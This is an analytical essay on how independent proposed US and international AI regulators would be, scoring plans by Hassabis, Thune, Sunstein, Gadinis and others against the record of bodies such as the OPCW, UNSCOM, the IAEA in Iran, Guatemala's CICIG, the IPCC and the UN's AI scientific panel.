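The AI Office, which the European Commission created in early 2024, oversees the most powerful AI models. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency, and the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI and the British institute can do none of this without the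 provider's consent.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which protects it from national governments. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French or German minister who wanted leniency for a national AI company could lobby for it but not order it. No single government can cut the office's budget or dismiss its head.

The AI Office has no similar protection from the Commission. Its head is an ordinary Commission official. The commissioners decide on fines and are also responsible for making European industry competitive. The office has staff who promote the use of AI as well as staff who enforce the rules. The Commission's case against Austria showed that it would not accept this arrangement in a national privacy authority.

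Outsiders have some ways to push a reluctant Commission. The Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and the European Parliament can question commissioners. A company can challenge a fine in court, but challenging the Commission's failure to impose one is much harder. A decision not to investigate may leave little public record, and people who think a model is unsafe usually have no right to make the Commission act.

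The greatest pressure on the office probably comes from trade. Most of the developers it supervises are American, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade relations with the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. An official who recommends a large fine against an American developer is asking the commissioners to risk a trade dispute that could cost European carmakers far more than the fine would raise.

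## Proposed national AI regulators tested against this evidence

In 2026, American politicians, executives and law professors proposed several AI regulators stronger than CAISSI. The record of older oversight bodies suggests where each would be weak, but only if an AI regulator would face similar pressures.

### How far the comparison holds

AI regulators would most resemble election commissions in how they are appointed and funded. A president or minister would usually choose the regulator's head, a legislature or department would set its budget, and its findings could embarrass those who appoint and fund it. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) examines British public bodies that do scientific work, such as the national weather service and the medicines regulator. Most of these bodies depend heavily on ministers for money, ministers appoint almost all of their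 leaders, and a government could dismantle some of them with little involvement from Parliament. The study argues for reform and identifies weaknesses in the rules rather than actual interference. Still, it suggests that technical agencies are vulnerable in the same ways as election commissions.

A bigger difference is that tests of advanced AI models would soon produce national security secrets, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out no inspection of a stockbroker has ever done. Its three contributors, two of them former AI officials at US government agencies, warn that mishandling such findings could turn the regulator into an offshoot of the intelligence services. Too much caution could leave dangerous abilities unexamined. A regulator with classified findings would also have less of the public protection that helped save Ukraine's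 anti-corruption agencies.

An AI regulator also needs access to models that companies own. An election commission holds the ballots, but AI developers currently decide whether outsiders can test their models, and they grant access under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. A government that wants less scrutiny may only have to do nothing when a company refuses. It can also dismiss an unwelcome test result more easily than an unwelcome vote count, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure what these models can do.

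Few citizens follow model testing, although many care about AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In a poll for Pagel and colleagues, Britons of every party supported independent expert bodies. They also opposed tighter control of these bodies by a new government, even one they had voted for. But respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and in Driscoll and Nelson's experiment, party loyalty made people less willing to punish an attack even on the Supreme Court.

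An AI regulator may have no ally with as direct an interest in its work as an opposition party usually has in an honest vote count, because a government that wants to lead in AI and a company that wants to sell its model can both gain when the model's problems go unreported. Their interests sometimes diverge. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed another model at the government's request. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies called these demands excessive. Financial firms worried about cyberattacks also want the models checked.

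The older evidence therefore applies fairly directly to appointments, dismissals and budgets, but it is a weaker guide to whether the public would defend an AI regulator.

### The proposals and where they stand

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. AI developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model distributed in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, while industry would supply most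 of the computing power and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE.

Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

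A few days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Its proposed regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it, and it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test. In September Trump asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact but did not announce a body to monitor it, which suggests that he had not adopted either plan.

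Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has been negotiating a bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that Thune wants an office that can block a model's release. Press accounts of the draft broadly agree. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that a developer could challenge a blocked release in federal court.

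In *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, Kight (2026) reports that Thune himself described a milder proposal, which let developers choose whether to have their models tested before release. Democrats wanted to make the tests compulsory, and one of them, Maria Cantwell, wanted to give the Commerce Department the power to write AI rules. Thune feared this would give the executive too much power. His objection has some force, because the Democrats' changes would give more power over AI companies to a department that answers to President Trump.

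Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by late September. In October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and are planning many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In September he suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, although Thune told Kight that the president was "not really dug in".

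Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, has proposed a five-member commission to regulate AI. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) would give it the power to investigate, demand regular reports from developers, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein calls the paper's notes preliminary, and he is undecided about whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should have to fund it. He doubts that Congress can protect the members from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so he suggests that a president might publicly promise to dismiss them only for cause, though nobody could enforce that promise.

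Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI until a new cabinet agency is in place. The president would nominate the agency's head and could dismiss them, as with any other department. Newsweek reports that Sanders has since declared a national emergency over AI and wants to ban superintelligence, but he would need many more votes than he has shown.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would keep AI oversight out of the president's control by giving it to private bodies. A standards board would write rules for developers of the most powerful models, and outside auditors would check that the developers followed them. His precedent is accounting, where the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board separated the rule-writers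 from the industry that paid for them. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Gadinis writes that in September the state "registered the inspectors", meaning outside auditors, but they still lack a written standard to inspect against. The Senate draft could undo some of California's work because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

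### Scores on five questions

The table gives each proposal 2 points for strong protection, 1 for partial protection and 0 for little or none. A range means that some details are undecided, disputed or unreported. Hanretty and Koop warn against treating a statute's silence as weakness, and the same caution applies to plans that are not yet law.

| Proposal | Choice and removal of head | Control of money | Guaranteed access to models | Freedom to publish | Likely defenders | Total out of 10 |
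|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Gadinis's private board | 2 | 1 | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Hassabis's standards body | 1 | 1 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 1 | 3–6 |
| Treasury plan | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 1 | 1–6 |
| California's registered auditors | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 | 2–5 |
| Sanders's cabinet agency | 0 | 1 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0 | 1–4 |
| Thune's office | 0 | 0 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0 | 0–3 |

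**Choice and removal of the head.** A president can dismiss the heads of Thune's office and Sanders's agency at will, so both score 0. Sunstein's commission could earn a point if a president made the promise Sunstein suggests. Weingast's theory implies that a clear public rule can help citizens see when it has been broken, even if no court enforces it. Gadinis's board scores 2 because regulators could block an appointment but not dismiss a member who displeased them. Hassabis's board would also be private, but the federal officials supervising it would answer to the president.

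Even a score of 2 does not guarantee independent members. In Western Europe, governments put more of their allies in charge of regulators with strong legal protection than of those with weaker protection. Companies and politicians would have a similar reason to compete for seats on a private board that was hard to remove.

**Control of the money.** The Federal Reserve is the best American example of secure funding. As Caputo (2024) explains in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, it is funded by interest on government securities instead of appropriations from Congress. None of the AI proposals has an equivalent, but the compulsory levy Sunstein is considering comes closest, since companies could not withhold it and Congress would not have to renew it each year. Many European data protection authorities say they lack resources even though the law entitles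 them to enough, so a levy with a fixed formula would be safer than a general promise of adequate funding. Thune's office scores 0 because it would share a department's budget, as CAISSI does.

**Access to models.** Sunstein's commission scores 2 because the law would let it investigate developers and demand reports. The Senate bill would also score 2 if the commerce secretary could send auditors, but 0 if developers could decline testing. Hassabis's plan starts with voluntary access and may never make it compulsory, because the companies would have the most influence over the body while it was trying to prove itself. Gadinis's auditors would need a law, or pressure from investors or insurers, to get into a company that refused them.

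Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general way around its safeguards and published the result. METR, an independent testing organisation, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four developers. But companies can end such arrangements, and outside testers still want better ones. In September more than 200 researchers and others signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testers, that asked all leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies (Transluce's *Governance*).

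**Freedom to publish.** No proposal clearly lets the body publish without permission, so none scores 2. Sunstein would have the commission report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, possibly in classified and public versions. A fixed date would make a missing report easy to notice, and is one of the few ways to recreate the public attention an election attracts. But the president could dismiss the members before the report appeared, and officials would still control what was classified. Gadinis's standards would be public, although developers would probably insist on keeping parts of the audits confidential. The other plans leave open whether the body could publish without permission, which can lead to a halt in publication, as it did at CAISSI.

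**Likely defenders.** A new body has no reputation, so none of the proposals scores 2 here either. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's plan, and the Treasury meant its plan to appeal to both banks and AI developers. Such allies are powerful but may not stay loyal. Members of Sunstein's commission could at least protest publicly if the president dismissed a colleague. Presidential orders to a cabinet secretary or an office in the Commerce Department would seem normal, and as in Indonesia, interference that looks like ordinary administration is hard to organise against.

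The scores are judgements, and changing one or two would reorder the middle of the table. The totals also count each protection separately. If Justice Sotomayor is right that other safeguards mean little without removal protection, 5 to 7 points is too high for Sunstein's commission, because the president could appoint members who chose not to use its powers.

### Industry funding and industry capture

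A body outside government avoids dismissal by the president but usually depends on industry money. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to credit ratings. A bank that sells a bond pays an agency to rate it, and can switch to another agency if it expects a low rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that then failed.

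The comparison is less damaging to Hassabis's plan than it first appears, because banks could play rating agencies off against one another, but there would be only one standards body. Once testing was compulsory, a developer could not avoid a strict test by paying a different tester. During the voluntary phase, however, a developer could leave, so the body would have a strong reason not to drive it away.

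The problem is more serious for private auditors who compete for clients. Gadinis would separate the standards board from industry money, which would protect the people who write the rules but not necessarily those who check compliance. Accounting had the same weakness. The auditor Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that paid it tens of millions of dollars a year, until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss them at will. The accounting model therefore also depends on officials whom the president can influence.

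FINRA tries to limit industry influence by requiring that governors who represent the public outnumber those who represent the brokers, so the industry cannot win a vote on its own. Critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public representatives acquire conflicts of interest. For example, an expert could join the board from a university and later take research money from a developer, and the rule would still count that person as a public governor. Hassabis's plan for a board of independent experts is open to the same drift, particularly because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Periodically checking each member's income would help more than a seat count alone.

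A majority on the board also doesn't give the public control over the information it receives. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen said industry shapes which problems policymakers discuss and which measurements they use, and nine said it controls information selectively. The study interviewed nobody from industry and covers influence on policy in general, so it does not show how often capture happens. But it suggests that companies could capture a standards body without anyone rigging a test, by steering it towards tests they expect to pass.

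Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a result against the public interest. By that definition, industry funding creates a risk of capture but is not capture in itself. Compulsory fees from financial firms funded Britain's Financial Services Authority, yet it was still blamed for light-touch regulation. This suggests that a levy like Sunstein's would protect a regulator's income better than its judgement.

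The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes dividing the work by funding source. Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, while developers could fund shared testing equipment open to every evaluator. This is better than a balanced board because it removes industry money from the decision where it would do the most harm. But neutral money is hard to find. A hostile president or Congress can cut government funding, and most private donors interested in AI have ties to the industry.

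In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …*, Steele (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. OpenAI's history supports this warning. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had full legal power over the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Caputo blames the board's lack of any base from which to resist the company, and recommends giving safety staff inside AI companies protection from removal and a separate fund. Evidently a private body, like a public one, can have strong formal independence but little independence in practice.

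A private body may not be safe from the government either. A president who cannot dismiss the board can still pressure the companies that fund it and supply its models. The export controls of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two products, showed how quickly such pressure can work. If the president disliked a planned report, a developer that needed export permission or a government contract might ask the board to delay it. This is slower and less certain than dismissing an official, but it would leave less evidence.

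### Rankings under three kinds of government

Sunstein's commission ranks first under a tolerant government, meaning one that dislikes criticism but respects legal limits and custom. The commission could compel developers to cooperate, and the president would probably keep a promise not to dismiss its members. Hassabis's body would rank second if testing became compulsory. Gadinis's board would be less valuable because public officials could do the same work with stronger powers and less industry money. Even Thune's office could do well, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done inside a ministry. Public bodies are preferable in part because industry capture is the greater danger under such a government.

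Under a hostile government that weakens oversight by every legal means but still obeys most court orders, Gadinis's board would move to first place if a law had already given its auditors access, and California's auditors would rise to second. The president cannot dismiss California's officials or legislators, so Congress would have to override the state's law openly. Hassabis's body would come third because the government could put pressure on it through its federal supervisor and the companies that fund it. Sunstein's commission would fall below all three because the president could replace its members in a day. The Treasury plan, Thune's office and Sanders's agency would offer little resistance. A country that cannot predict its next government would do best to combine a public commission with outside auditors who receive the same test records. Capturing both would take longer, and the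 auditors could reveal what the commission left out.

Under an authoritarian government, none of these bodies could safely report what the rulers wanted to hide. Courts would not protect a private board, and its funders would obey the state. The ranking would then depend on how much harm the government could do with each body after capturing it. Sanders's agency and a commission with licensing powers would be the most dangerous, since the government could use them to shut down rivals' AI systems and approve its own. A private board with no power to block a release would be the least harmful, and copies of its standards and past audits held abroad might still be useful there.

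## The record of international inspectorates and scientific panels

No single government can dismiss the head of an international body, a protection that a national AI regulator may lack. But member states jointly choose the head and fund the body, and each decides whether to let its staff into the country. Member states also approve the text of some scientific panels' summaries. A government that dislikes a finding can lobby the other members or keep the inspectors out.

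A small state can obstruct inspectors at home but has little influence over what they do elsewhere. A state that pays much of the budget can threaten the whole organisation, and one with a large intelligence service can offer help that inspectors find hard to refuse. Every inspectorate also needs the cooperation of the host government, on whose territory it works.

### The removal of José Bustani

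The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. In May 2000 its member states reappointed its first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, by acclamation for a second term due to end in May 2005. Less than two years later the United States, a major funder, asked him to resign.

The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) describes the votes that led to Bustani's dismissal. In March 2002 the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states. Seventeen supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all the council's members, or 28. The United States then called a special session of the conference of member states, where abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds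 majority. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

The change of meeting mattered because of how each one counts votes:

Council: 17 ÷ 41 = 41% of all members

Conference: 48 ÷ (48 + 7) = 87% of those voting for or against

Slightly under half of the states taking part in the conference voted for the dismissal. The March motion would also have passed under the conference's rule, with 17 of 22 votes, or 77%. A rule that counts abstentions as opposition therefore protects an oversight body, because many governments will abstain when a powerful state presses them.

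The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had also threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He has since said that it really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there before the American invasion. The tribunal called the stated reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague", but did not rule on the American motive or the quality of his management.

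Bustani had taken his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision, which no employment court could review. The tribunal disagreed, holding that letting member states dismiss the head of an organisation at will would expose officials to "pressures and to political change". It ruled that member states could end a term early only for grave misconduct, after a hearing before an independent and impartial body.

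The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He did not ask for his job back, and his successor had been in office for about a year when the judgment came in July 2003. The ruling gives later heads of international bodies a strong legal argument. But Bustani, like the Hungarian data protection commissioner, won his case after the government that wanted him gone had succeeded, and the damages were trivial for an organisation with so many members.

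### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, so the inspectors needed intelligence, and only a few countries could supply it.

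Iraq accused the commission of spying for the United States and expelled its American inspectors in late 1997. Iraq had an obvious interest in discrediting the inspectors, but early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to these reports, the Americans had not told the commission's leaders. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied that it had served any one country.

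The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq did not let the commission back. The spying charge was partly true, and it was also useful to a government with weapons programmes to hide. Few of the commission's defenders could answer it convincingly, because the commission's staff, aircraft and much of its information came from the United States, the country Iraq accused.

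In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with UNMOVIC, which corrected some of these faults. Its inspectors were UN employees who could not take instructions from governments, and the UN paid for their work from Iraqi oil revenue it held. Hans Blix, its head, insisted that governments could give the inspectors intelligence on where to look, but that the inspectors would not collect information for them in return.

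The new inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. In early 2003 Blix reported that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, which was unwelcome in Washington. The United States invaded in March anyway, and its own search teams later found no stockpiles either. The redesign apparently made the inspectors independent enough to contradict the most powerful member of the Security Council, but it could not force that member to act on their findings.

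### Iran's restrictions on nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. As a host government, Iran has reduced what the agency's inspectors can see without needing to influence its leadership or budget. Some of the steps Iran took were legal.

| Date | What Iran did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
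| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and stopped declaring new facilities at the planning stage | No visits beyond declared sites and no checks on centrifuge workshops |
| September 2023 | Withdrew its approval of several inspectors | The loss of about a third of the most experienced core group |
| July 2025 | Passed a law suspending cooperation | No agreed procedure for inspections |
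| November 2025 | Ended a two-month-old agreement on how inspections would resume | No reports on the bombed sites or the uranium in them |

Governments may normally refuse particular inspectors. Iran used this right against specialists in uranium enrichment, the process that can produce material for a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could not overrule the decision. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted the step but called it "disproportionate and unprecedented".

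On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board of 35 states found that Iran was not complying with its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Further American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites, and the only plant they had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, from June 2025, was 440.9 kg, which could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it a little further (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear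 agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, so they had missed about 17 checks. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency did not know exactly where it was. They had been due to visit it on the day the Israeli strikes began.

Iran blames the attackers. Its ambassador told the November board meeting that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, and it raised the confidentiality of inspectors' findings after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme.

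These objections have some merit. A list of surviving buildings and their contents would be useful to an air force, and Iraq's experience shows that a powerful state may misuse an inspectorate. But the objections do not explain the steps Iran took in 2021 and 2023, and they are weaker for undamaged facilities. The IAEA confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities, and Bushehr accounts for only three of those 13.

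Iran could not make the International Atomic Energy Agency certify what its inspectors had not seen. In its June 2026 report, the agency said it could provide no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stockpile, and its board released the report to the public within a week. The agency's analysts also used commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. An inspectorate can therefore stay honest after losing access, but it cannot establish whether Iran is building a bomb by admitting what it doesn't know.

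It also does not bring the inspectors back. In June 2026 the agency's board urged Iran to restore full cooperation. Three months later the UK government and its allies said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that they regretted that Iran had disregarded the request. The board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action there.

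### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala's government invited the UN to set up the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) under an agreement signed in 2006. The commission's foreign and local investigators worked with Guatemalan prosecutors on organised crime and corruption. The UN secretary-general appointed its head and foreign governments paid for it, so Guatemala's president could neither dismiss the head nor cut the budget. But its mandate lasted only two years at a time, and Guatemala had to agree to each renewal.

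In 2015 the commission exposed a customs fraud that led to the resignation and arrest of President Otto Pérez Molina. His successor, Jimmy Morales, campaigned as an honest outsider and at first supported the commission. Then its investigators and the prosecutors brought a case against his son and brother, and in August 2017 they asked for Morales himself to be stripped of immunity over illegal campaign funding.

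Morales responded within days by declaring the commission's head, Iván Velásquez, unwelcome in the country. Guatemala's Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion. In August 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate, while military vehicles stood outside the commission's offices. A few days later he barred Velásquez, who was abroad, from returning, and the government kept him out even after the court ruled that he could come back. In January 2019 the government tried to end the agreement immediately. The court suspended that decision too, but the mandate ran out on 3 September 2019 and the commission closed.

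Guatemalan judges could therefore protect the commission only until the agreement expired. The United States, one of the commission's main funders, had defended it strongly in earlier years but reacted mildly in 2018. Ukraine's lenders later achieved more by applying firmer pressure, but Ukraine's government was using their money to fight a war.

After the commission left, the local prosecutors and judges who had worked with it were still under the government's power. The attorney general dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the prosecutors' anti-corruption unit, in 2021, and he fled the country. Virginia Laparra, the prosecutor convicted in 2022, had worked in the same unit. An international inspectorate that relies on local staff needs a plan for them after it leaves, because its own employees can usually go home.

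### Government approval of climate summaries

Scientific panels need no access to secret sites, but governments may still influence what they publish. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces long reports every six or seven years, each with a short summary for policymakers. Scientists draft the summary, and government delegates then approve it line by line. The delegates must reach consensus, so a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments do not edit line by line.

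The best-known dispute took place in Berlin in April 2014, over the summary on how to limit emissions. Figures in the draft grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fast in upper-middle-income countries. Delegates removed the figures because governments feared that such groupings could influence the coming negotiations over who should cut emissions. They also removed most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a senior author of the chapter behind that section, protested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which specialists could consult but few ministers would read.

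Studies of the process suggest that what happened in Berlin was not typical of the summaries as a whole. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared successive drafts of the summaries from that round of reports and found that the approval meetings made them longer. Much of what governments added clarified or qualified the text. Governments seem to press hardest on findings that assign responsibility to countries, and less on the physical science. Comparing drafts can miss some of their influence, because authors who know that a sentence will provoke a delegation may leave it out of the first draft. European judges worried about the same prior compliance in data protection authorities.

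Approval also has a benefit that independent reports lack, because a government that has accepted every sentence of the summary cannot easily disown it at the next negotiation. This trade-off would be even harder for an AI panel, since six years is a very long time in AI and most of the sensitive findings would concern a handful of countries.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

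The United States demanded a General Assembly vote on appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, as Digital Watch reported in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Ukraine abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not stop the panel despite having the strongest AI industry.

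The panel publishes an annual report and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel reviews existing research and cannot test a model, demand documents or visit a data centre. Its mandate excludes military AI, which includes some of the subjects governments would most like to keep secret.

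Within those limits the panel is freer than the IPCC. The UN states that it does not review or approve the panel's findings, and no government has to agree to the text. Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have a bigger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is an insider's account from one side. He also notes that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the panel, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, including those on conflicts of interest.

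The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. In the accompanying press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is some evidence of independence, because neither governments nor companies would have chosen that message. But the warning is about AI in general, and it would be a harder test for the panel to find that one country's regulator, or one company's safety testing, was inadequate.

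Money is a weaker point, because the resolution gave the panel no new budget. It told the UN to support the panel within existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported unease among experts that technology firms could be donors. The preliminary report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology industry.

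Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel did not disclose the amounts, the conditions or its members' individual interests. They also found that it presented its members as largely in agreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point", and relied heavily on evidence from AI developers despite warning that developers assess their own systems. They do not accuse the panel of being captured, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

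Industry capture is probably a more immediate danger for this panel than political capture. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution, *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento del Panel Científico Internacional* (2025), allows this because it requires candidates to declare conflicts of interest and permits up to two members from any one employer. According to Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026), the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September 2026 after an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Declaring a conflict does not keep a member out of the discussion. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee with rules on when members must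 withdraw, and pooled funding so that no donor can be matched to a particular report.

Governments also keep two less visible means of control over the panel, through its secretariat and its renewal. They had not wanted the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and had asked for support from across the UN system. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, but the UN says it does not direct the scientific work. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel during a review in its 2027–28 session, before the members' terms end in February 2029. Guatemala's commission shows how governments can use a renewal date against a body they cannot otherwise control. A panel that expects a vote on its future has a reason to avoid offending governments just beforehand.

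### Proposals that would go further

In September 2026 more than 100 experts called for a global body on AI. Whether such a body could inspect anything, including data centres, would depend on the treaty that states were willing to sign. Of the best-known proposals, only an agency modelled on the IAEA is clearly meant to carry out inspections.

| Body or proposal | Advise or inspect? | Whose work it would examine | What governments could withhold |
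|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Advise | Published research | Renewal and money |
| Manchester Compact | Set principles, with expert checks possible later | AI developers | Agreement, and any law to enforce it |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Inspect | Developers and states | Entry, approval of inspectors, money and information |

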